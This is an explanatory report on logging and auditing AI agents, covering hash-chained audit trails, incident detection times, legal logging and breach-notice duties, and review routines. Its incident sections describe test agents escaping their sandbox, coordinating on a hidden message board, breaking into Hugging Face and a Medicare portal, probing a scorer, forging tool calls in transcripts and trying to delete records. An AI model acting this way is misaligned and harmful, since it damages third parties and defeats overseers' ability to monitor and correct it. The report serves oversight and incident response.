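Suppose the text of the second entry is the two rows that the database returned. To erase it, the company deletes *t*₂ and *s*₂ but leaves *c*₂ in the chain. An auditor can still recompute every hash, because none depended directly on the deleted text, and can still check the texts of the first and third entries against *c*₁ and *c*₃. The second entry's metadata still show that a query took place at 10:02 and returned customer data, but the rows are gone.

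The salt is necessary because short or predictable texts are easy to guess. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values. A single modern graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so it could hash every possible number and find the match in ten seconds at most. An unsalted hash therefore does little to protect a phone number. The same is true of birth dates, account numbers, common passwords, and short prompts that a company logs as unsalted hashes.

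With a random salt of 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each phone number, far more than any computer could try. This works only if the salt stays secret. Websites that store hashed passwords usually keep the salt next to the hash, where it makes an attacker guess each password separately. In an audit trail, someone who had the salt could find the phone number in ten seconds, so the company has to delete the salt together with the text, including any copies in backups.

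Salting also prevents some useful searches. If the same phone number appears in two entries, the different salts produce different hashes, so an investigator cannot see that the entries concern the same person. If a company instead uses one secret key for all the hashes, equal numbers produce equal hashes, and investigators can link the entries without reading the numbers. But anyone who steals the key can use it to find all the numbers by guessing. Deleting the key would prevent this and keep the links between existing entries, but nobody could then check any of the remaining texts against the chain. The company therefore cannot erase one customer's number by deleting the key without affecting everybody's records.

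The investigator cannot recover what the company erases. If a customer later produces a printout and claims it shows the deleted rows, nobody can confirm or refute this without the salt. The case for erasure is also less clear when an entry concerns several people. In the customer email case, the person whose address leaked may want the company to delete the entry, while the recipient of the email or the employee under suspicion may need it to show what happened. If the company stored each customer's row as a separate text with its own salt, it could at least erase one row and keep the other.

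A system that can delete text without breaking the chain also makes it easy for a dishonest operator to destroy evidence. The company could delete the rows that show its mistake and call this routine data protection. Each deletion should therefore create its own entry recording when it happened, who approved it and which retention rule or request it followed. If the chain shows that the company erased the second entry's text the day after the complaint, under a rule that allowed 30 days, an auditor has good reason to ask why.

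## What records revealed, and when, in real incidents

Even a complete and well-protected record is of no use until somebody reads it. Detection time is the time between an action and the moment someone responsible learns of it. After a leak, several people may need to learn of it, and they rarely do so together. The delay before the affected party hears anything therefore has three parts:

*T* = *d* + *a* + *n*

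*d* is the time from the action to its discovery, *a* the time from discovery to attribution (working out whose agent was responsible), and *n* the time from attribution to notification.

In the customer email case, *d* was one day and ended when the recipient complained. The company's log did not shorten *d* because nobody had checked it. After the complaint, a good trace could cut *a* from days to minutes, and a list of the rows the agent had read could shorten *n* by showing whom to notify. To shorten *d*, a person or a program has to check the log before anyone complains. Nobody did this during the three weeks in which a coding agent sent out its company's passwords.

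### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following sequence, in UTC:

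- **8 July:** Agents reach the public internet. They also start leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplies software packages.
- **9 July:** They take over a program on an outside cloud service, which becomes their base.
- **11 to 13 July:** They attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether the breach affected its own data.
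- **19 July:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face.

Hugging Face discovered the attack fairly quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security data, and several weak signals together revealed the intrusion. The attack began on a Saturday, and the company wrote on a Thursday that it had detected it "earlier this week", so *d* was probably about two days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed the company down somewhat.

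Identifying the model responsible took another week. By 16 July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model had produced them. OpenAI had the missing evidence in its own agents' messages and transcripts, but nobody there had connected them to the break-in.

The alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because it knew an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The two companies solved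 the case by comparing records, which they could have done three days earlier if OpenAI had asked a different question on 17 July.

### Warnings that staff had already read

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, and some OpenAI staff knew. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

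On 5 July, after the agents' traffic brought down the package server, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

This makes *d* hard to measure, because either of two events could count as discovery. An employee saw the forbidden behaviour more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood the danger until a week after the attack had started. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The 27 June case looks more like a failure to act, because the alert worked and people investigated it.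 A fuller log would not have helped, because the staff had no rule that such behaviour must stop a test.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning often mentioned what they were doing. However, OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate may be too favourable. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

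### What the surviving records established

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions by matching records from its own systems with logs from the outside computer that the agents had used as a base. It retrieved some of these logs while fighting off the intrusion. It concluded that the agents had read the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently related to the benchmark, and some data about search queries.

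Nobody could have analysed the attack log by hand in a reasonable time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Hugging Face had language models analyse the log, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to investigate its logs this way should test its chosen model before an incident.

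The most detailed account of the agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but used about USD 400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

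OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with chains of thought. The board held 1.2 million entries, but agents had split many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

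Attributing the messages was laborious. The agents used names they had made up, and according to OpenAI, the July board did not require a login to post, so no credential identified the author. The investigators had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, working mainly from the agents' commands, inferred that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but their messages and chains of thought show that they expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, which it did not do. A command to copy a file looks the same under either explanation, so Hugging Face could hardly have distinguished between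 the two using only its own logs.

### What the records could not settle

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamp for each action, and OpenAI said it did not have time to reconstruct the missing timestamps. Wijk and colleagues estimated them instead and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. A sequence accurate to within a few minutes is enough to follow an attack over several days, but it may not show which of two agents acted first.

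Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, partly because the temporary computing environments had reset, and an unknown share of the transcripts ended early. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

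Agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such false tool calls. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them.

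Deletion is harder to rule out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy of the message board, agents had administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way. If an outside witness had received regular hashes of the board from 8 July onwards, nobody would have to rely on that judgement.

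OpenAI itself nearly lost some of the earlier evidence. It cleared the first message board when it rebuilt the package server in early July, but its responders had already preserved the server's storage. This is probably why the technical report can date the board's first post to 17:06 on 12 May. Restoring a broken service often conflicts with preserving evidence, and staff who think they are dealing with an ordinary outage have little reason to make a copy.

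Hugging Face's reconstruction also depended on luck. The logs on the outside computer belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face recovered only some of them. If the agents had deleted those logs, or if the cloud service had shut the program down sooner, Hugging Face would have had to rely on records from its own systems.

Finally, there was far more text than three people could read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which used one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages, and one missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The investigators noticed no lies but say they might not have detected them. The number of participants is therefore a good estimate, but less certain than a count that people have checked line by line.

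### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in an internal test hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

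Services Australia did not notice the break-in. OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done, but nobody looked for it until after the attack on Hugging Face, when the company began searching old tests and training runs for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, says that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. That makes *d* at most 55 days. Attribution took no extra time, because OpenAI found the break-in by reading its own agent's records.

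OpenAI then waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notice at 2.42 a.m. to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later and began validating it after the weekend. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

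Records had little to do with this part of the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information. Such delays are not unusual. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency itself took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches. The comparison is rough, because the agency was reporting to a regulator, while OpenAI was reporting to the organisation its agent had broken into.

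Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent's requests before the agent got around the restrictions, so a monitor that counted blocked requests might have provided a warning. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

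OpenAI gave the first account of what the agent took. It wrote in an email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. Australian investigators can check this independently only if the portal's own logs still cover that morning in June.

### An alert that staff acted on

Wijk and colleagues note that another company's agents also improvised a message board, during a cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data, and staff contained the activity within an hour.

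Like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, the institute's alert came from software monitoring a test in progress. OpenAI's staff investigated and let the test continue, while the institute's staff stopped the activity. The institute's staff may have had an easier decision, because outgoing data is a clearer sign of a leak than a scan of an internal network. One success does not show how often such monitoring works, but it shows that *d* need not last days or weeks when agents act quickly.

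### The cases compared

The attack on Hugging Face appears twice in this table, because the two companies discovered it separately:

| Case | What led to discovery | Action to discovery | Discovery to attribution | Attribution to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from its own side | Software sorting security data | About 2 days | About 7 days | Same day |
| Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | Alert about other activity by the agents | 8 days | 1 day | Same day |
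| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review of old runs | Up to 55 days | None | 29 days |
| AI Security Institute | Monitoring of outgoing data | Contained within an hour | None | No figure |

IBM's argument could mean that missing records make a leak more likely, longer or more costly in its aftermath. The cases offer little support for the claim that they make a leak more likely. OpenAI had enormous records, and its agents still broke into other organisations' systems. The warnings in May and June suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by acting on what its staff had seen, but this is an argument for better responses to alerts. None of the cases involves a comparable group of agents without records.

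The evidence that leaks last longer without traceability is mixed. Monitoring helped Hugging Face and the AI Security Institute stop agents that were still active, which probably limited the damage. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had kept any access to the portal, so the 55 days before discovery probably did not increase what the agent took. However, the vulnerability remained open to anyone else who found it during those 55 days and the 29 days that followed.

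The cases best support the claim that records help after an incident. Hugging Face could name the five datasets the agents had read, so it did not have to warn every customer that their data might have been taken. Without the transcripts, nobody could have counted the agents or corrected the first explanation of their aim. In Australia, the government had to start its investigation from an email sent by the company whose agent had broken in.

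### The leaks that leave no record

These cases are poor evidence about leaks in general because they were all discovered. A leak that leaves no record is much less likely to be discovered and reported, so published cases come mostly from organisations with good records, even if leaks are more common elsewhere.

AI companies are particularly likely to have such records because they keep transcripts of training and testing for research. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 processors at a cost of more than USD 500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, it had informed over 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites. The value of that statement as evidence depends on what Anthropic recorded and how thoroughly it searched.

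The same problem distorts detection times. Suppose a company has ten leaks, discovers four after an average of 25 days and never discovers the other six. Its average detection time is 25 days, but that would rise to 93 days if the company improved its search and found a fifth leak after a year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so it will not find any earlier break-in.

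## Duties and routines for keeping and reviewing records

OpenAI could search its agents' old runs because it keeps transcripts for research. A company whose agent answers billing questions doesn't have that reason to keep transcripts and may keep few records unless a law or its own rules require more.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes logging duties only on high-risk systems, a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. *Article 19* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep these logs for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.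 Some purposes call for a longer period, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override the minimum.

If an organisation keeps records for only six months, the first entries relevant to a leak could be gone by the time it discovers the leak. The organisations in IBM's 2025 study took about that long on average to identify a breach.

Providers and deployers also only have to keep the logs they control. If the agent in the customer email case were high-risk and the outside service held the only record of what it had sent back, neither article would clearly require the service to keep that record.

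Article 12 leaves the content of the logs largely open. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for agents, so a company could log every tool call, leave out approvals and still argue that it complied. Article 12 itself also does not require any protection against later edits.

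The three articles do not apply yet because the European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the articles take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The article containing this exemption does not specify whether switching an agent to a newer model counts as a significant change.

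### Agents outside the high-risk category

Annex III includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that answers billing questions belongs to none of these areas, so Articles 12, 19 and 26 will not cover it, even if it reads customer records all day. The coding agent that sent out its company's passwords would probably not be covered either. A system's purpose makes it high-risk, not the amount of data it handles or its freedom to act. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body can examine.

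Splitting a system into several agents may not keep it out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) require companies to assess systems with several agents from end to end, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Suppose the support agent passes customers' payment histories to a second agent, which decides who is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. The company would have to assess the two together, and the billing agent's logs could then come under the Act. An exception covers systems that do not materially affect decisions, but Gowling WLG describes it as narrow and says companies must document their reliance on it.

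### Breach notices and health records

Data protection law applies to the email agent whatever its risk category. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that decides how to use personal data to report a breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach. The company need not report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must still document the facts, the effects and its response. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay.

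The notice has to include, where possible, the approximate number of people and records affected. A company without a usable log may have to guess. It can submit the information in stages, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation first.

The AI Omnibus did not change this deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus is one part of a wider package the Commission published in November 2025. Another part proposed a 96-hour deadline and would require companies to notify authorities only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. Companies should check whether that proposal has become law before planning around either deadline.

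In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and health insurers to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs. An agent that reads patient files works inside such a system. HIPAA goes further than Article 12 in requiring someone to review the records, but the rule does not specify which fields to record or how often to review them.

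HIPAA also gives companies a reason to read their logs. They must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach, and the law treats a breach as discovered on the day the company would have known about it through reasonable diligence. If an alert arrives in March and nobody reads it, the 60 days could still start in March.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's non-binding Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI treats identity as a basic way to limit an agent's risks. It calls on organisations to track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it. In China, a 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration applies a similar idea nationally, with a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates.

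The researchers, developers and government bodies who defined auditability in 2026 also assigned logging duties. Developers should build software that records inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs and set up alerts. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, should keep records consistent across agents and companies.

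This division is useful when a company buys its support agent from a vendor. The vendor has to supply an approval field, the company has to switch it on, and whoever connects the agent to the outside service has to make sure the trace identifier goes with each request. A company that builds and runs everything itself has all three jobs. However, the person named to keep the records consistent does not thereby get access to another company's logs. Nian and colleagues list a related open problem, which is how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole.

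Contracts can solve some of this. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The email agent's company could ask for a similar agreement that also sets a fixed retention period and a deadline for handing over log entries after a complaint.

NIST, the US standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. The institute's draft on agent identity suggests standards for companies to consider but does not list records they should keep. NIST's older, voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers AI in general and, as Ojewale and colleagues note, calls for records that support oversight and investigation.

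### Before an agent goes live

A company first needs an inventory of its agents, because reviewers can't check logs they don't know exist. For the email agent, the entry would list its purpose, model version, tools, credentials, memory, data sources and log locations. The company will miss some agents if it only asks teams to register them, so it can also check which software holds access tokens to its databases and which accounts pay for AI services.

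The inventory should also record how its entries change over time. Ojewale and colleagues argue that prompts, tool descriptions and safety policies should have version numbers, with a record of who changed them and when. In their hypothetical example of a bank's mortgage assistant, an investigator needs to know which settings were active when a customer received bad advice and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They say that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

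Each agent needs an owner who can stop it at any hour, and that owner should be a named person rather than a team. The owner should also have written conditions for stopping the agent, because OpenAI's staff investigated an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue.

The owner and whoever handles data protection then decide what to log, starting from the company's rules. If customer data may leave only after approval, the log must record the class of data, the recipient and the approval. Before launch, the team can check the code for places where these fields would be missing. Nian and colleagues describe such a check on the email agent. It reveals that the mail tool writes no structured log and that the customer query has no approval step. A clean result does not prove that logging will work, so the team should also run a test with planned actions.

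### Review while it runs

Some events are serious enough to notify a person at once. For the email agent, a short list might be:

- A query returns more than one customer's rows, and the agent then drafts an email.
- The agent succeeds in sending an email after a policy check blocked an earlier version.
- The agent uses a tool or credential missing from the inventory.
- The mail server shows emails from the agent, but the agent's log has no entries for them.

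Alerts only catch problems that someone expected, so reviewers also have to read a sample of ordinary runs. The size of the sample depends on how rare the fault is. If a share *f* of runs contains a leak, and the reviewer always recognises one, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs includes at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one run in a hundred leaks data, a reviewer needs to sample about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one leak. At five minutes per run, that takes 25 hours. If one run in a thousand leaks data, the same chance requires about 3,000 runs and 250 hours.

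Sampling from suspicious runs takes much less time. Suppose 2 per cent of runs include a query that returned several customers' rows, and all the leaks are among them. An overall leak rate of one in a thousand then means a rate of one in twenty within this group. Reading 59 runs is then enough, which takes about five hours. The company should still read some runs from outside the group, because a leak from the agent's memory would not involve such a query.

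A rehearsal tests whether the records work together. Once or twice a year, someone picks an old email that the agent sent from the mail server and gives it to a colleague who did not build the agent. The colleague must find out who requested the email, what the agent had read and whether anyone approved it. The owner notes how long this took. Starting from the mail server matters because a sample from the agent's own log cannot include a run that the log missed.

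Many companies might struggle to verify what their AI agents did. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot show that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measured share. IBM's figures come from a vendor's surveys of policies, controls and incidents, while Nian and colleagues studied open-source projects. None of these sources gives an independent estimate of how many organisations can verify what their agents did. Regulators or researchers could produce one by asking a random sample of companies to reconstruct an agent run chosen by an outsider.

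An outside audit can work in much the same way. The auditor, not the company, should choose the runs, compare them with the logs of the database and mail server, and check the latest hash against a copy held elsewhere. The auditor also needs permission to read the underlying text, at least for the chosen runs, because an intact log doesn't prove that the emails were harmless.

### The first 72 hours after the complaint

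Suppose the recipient of the misdirected email complains at 10:00 on a Tuesday and attaches a copy. European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once an outsider gives it clear evidence of having received another customer's data. The 72-hour deadline therefore falls at 10:00 on Friday, even if nobody yet knows why the breach happened.

The owner must first limit the damage without destroying evidence. She removes the agent's permission to send email, suspends the routine deletion of log text and has the logs and the agent's memory copied before anyone repairs anything. A colleague asks the recipient to delete the message and confirm the deletion in writing.

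By Tuesday evening, the investigators should know what happened in this run. They find the email in the mail server's log and follow its trace identifier to the billing query, which returned two customers' rows. They also check the stored notes and the outside service's reply.

On Wednesday, they look for other victims. If the log records the customer numbers each query returned, they can list every run in which the agent received several customers' rows and then sent an email. Suppose there are 40 such runs in the past month. Two people can read those in a morning, and they find that six disclosed somebody else's details. Without those numbers in the log, they might have to read every email the agent sent that month.

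The company decides on Thursday whether to give notice. If one person had received a single postal address and deleted it, the company might reasonably conclude that a risk was unlikely and document the breach internally. Six disclosures, some mentioning late fees, make a notice more likely. The company sends what it has before 10:00 on Friday and adds the rest later, rather than waiting for a complete account, as OpenAI said it had done when explaining why it informed Services Australia so late. The company can also tell the six customers whose details it disclosed, whether or not the law requires it.

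The agent gets its permission back once the team has narrowed the query and rerun the six cases with the mail tool disconnected.

### An Auditability Card for the email agent

Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system come with an Auditability Card, a short disclosure modelled on the "model cards" that describe AI models. Five of its six questions correspond to their dimensions of auditability, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing. They want papers, benchmarks and agent frameworks to include a card, and suggest frameworks could fill in part of it automatically from their settings.

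After the repairs, the company might write this card for its agent:

| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Queries, memory reads, calls to the outside service, drafts and sends, with inputs and the customer numbers returned. In the last test, 48 of 50 planned actions appeared. |
| Which phases does it cover? | Lookup, drafting, blocked attempts, revision, approval and sending. It misses discussions that staff have in the chat program. |
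| Which rules can software check? | Approval before customer data leaves, and one customer's rows per billing question. A person has to judge whether a sentence identifies another customer. |
| Who appears in the responsibility chain? | The employee, both agents, the tool and the approver. The outside service appears only as a company name. |
| What protects the record? | A separate account, a hash chain and signatures. An outside auditor receives the latest hash every hour. |
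| What happens if logs are missing? | The mail server and database keep their own logs for 90 days. Nothing else records memory reads. |

The card makes some weaknesses easy to spot. For instance, the company could not investigate a leak from the agent's memory if the main log failed. But the card is only the company's own description. The one that Nian and colleagues fill in for their gateway, Aegis, contains no test results, and a vendor could give the same kind of answer about a log that often loses entries. Adding the result of a dated test, as in the first row, makes the answer easier to challenge.

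None of the six questions covers who reads the record. Nian and colleagues treat the delay between a violation and its detection as a measure of audit quality, not a condition of auditability. A seventh question about who reviews the record and how soon would be worth adding.

### Storage, staff time and false alarms

Storage is usually the smaller cost. Suppose a run has 20 passes through the agent loop, and each adds 10 kilobytes of text. The log takes 200 kilobytes if it stores only the new text, but 2,100 if it stores the whole prompt at every pass, because the harness resends all the earlier text each time. At 10,000 runs a day, six months of logs come to about 360 or 3,800 gigabytes, respectively. Plain cloud storage typically costs about two US cents per gigabyte a month, so the company pays about USD 7 or USD 76 a month. Products that make logs searchable can cost far more, which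 is a reason to index only the metadata and leave the full text in plain storage.

Staff time is a more serious objection. Aegis had a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent in its test. At that rate, 10,000 daily runs with ten calls each would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take 40 hours, the full working day of five people, who would soon start dismissing alarms without checking them.

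The company can reduce the load by alerting people only to combinations of events, as in the list for the email agent, and sending the rest to the weekly sample. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals. Both methods will miss some real leaks, so reviewers should also sample the events that the software dismissed. For a small company whose agent only reads public price lists, a basic log that someone checks occasionally is probably enough.

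Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries in response to the objection that auditability is too costly or invasive. They admit that they have not established which of these methods protect privacy and still leave enough detail for an audit. A company has to test this for its own agent, and a practice audit using the redacted log is a good way to do it.

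### Surveillance of employees

A log that ties each email to the employee who requested it also shows when she started work, how many customers she handled and how often she rejected the agent's draft. A manager could use this to rank employees' performance without collecting new data. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This duty would not apply to the email agent, which is not high-risk.

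The company can replace names with numbers in routine reviews, look up a name only for a specific incident, and log each lookup. It can also give employees a readable list of what the agent did on their behalf, which would help them catch errors before they approve a draft. These measures reduce but can't remove the risk that a manager will misuse the log, because investigators still need it to link actions to people. Staff have good reason to ask for a written ban on using the log to assess performance, and for someone outside their management to check the lookups.

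### Paperwork without scrutiny

A company can keep an inventory, a card and a full log without ever reviewing them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI. According to the paper, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs do not capture.

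The approval field in the email agent's log, for example, may show that a colleague approved the draft at 10:08, but not whether he read it. If the log also records that the draft was opened at 10:07:57, a reviewer can see that he spent three seconds on it. Recording the opening time makes the approval more informative but also worsens the surveillance problem.

A company can test more directly whether staff check drafts carefully by planting mistakes. If it adds ten invented leaks to drafts awaiting approval and staff stop only four, the approvals are a weak safeguard, however complete the records are. The same test works for the people who review sampled runs. The planted drafts must never reach a customer, and staff should know that such tests take place.

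### Records as evidence against the company

Lawyers may worry that a detailed log will help the other side, since it might show that the agent had mixed up customers for a month and that nobody had read an alert. Regulators can demand records too. For the AI systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's data, take copies and order the company to keep whatever the office needs to assess compliance.

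This risk is real, but having no log is often worse. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it follows the data protection principles, and it can escape liability for damage only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. If the outside service supplied the wrong person's details, the log may be the company's best evidence of that. The affected customers may also have copies of the emails, so deleting the log would not remove proof of the leak.

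A company can still limit what it keeps, but it should set a retention period before any dispute, follow it consistently, and suspend deletion once a complaint arrives. In the United States, courts can penalise a company that destroys relevant electronic records when it should have expected a lawsuit. Keeping alerts that nobody has time to read is the most dangerous practice, because the log is then proof that the company had the warning and did nothing.
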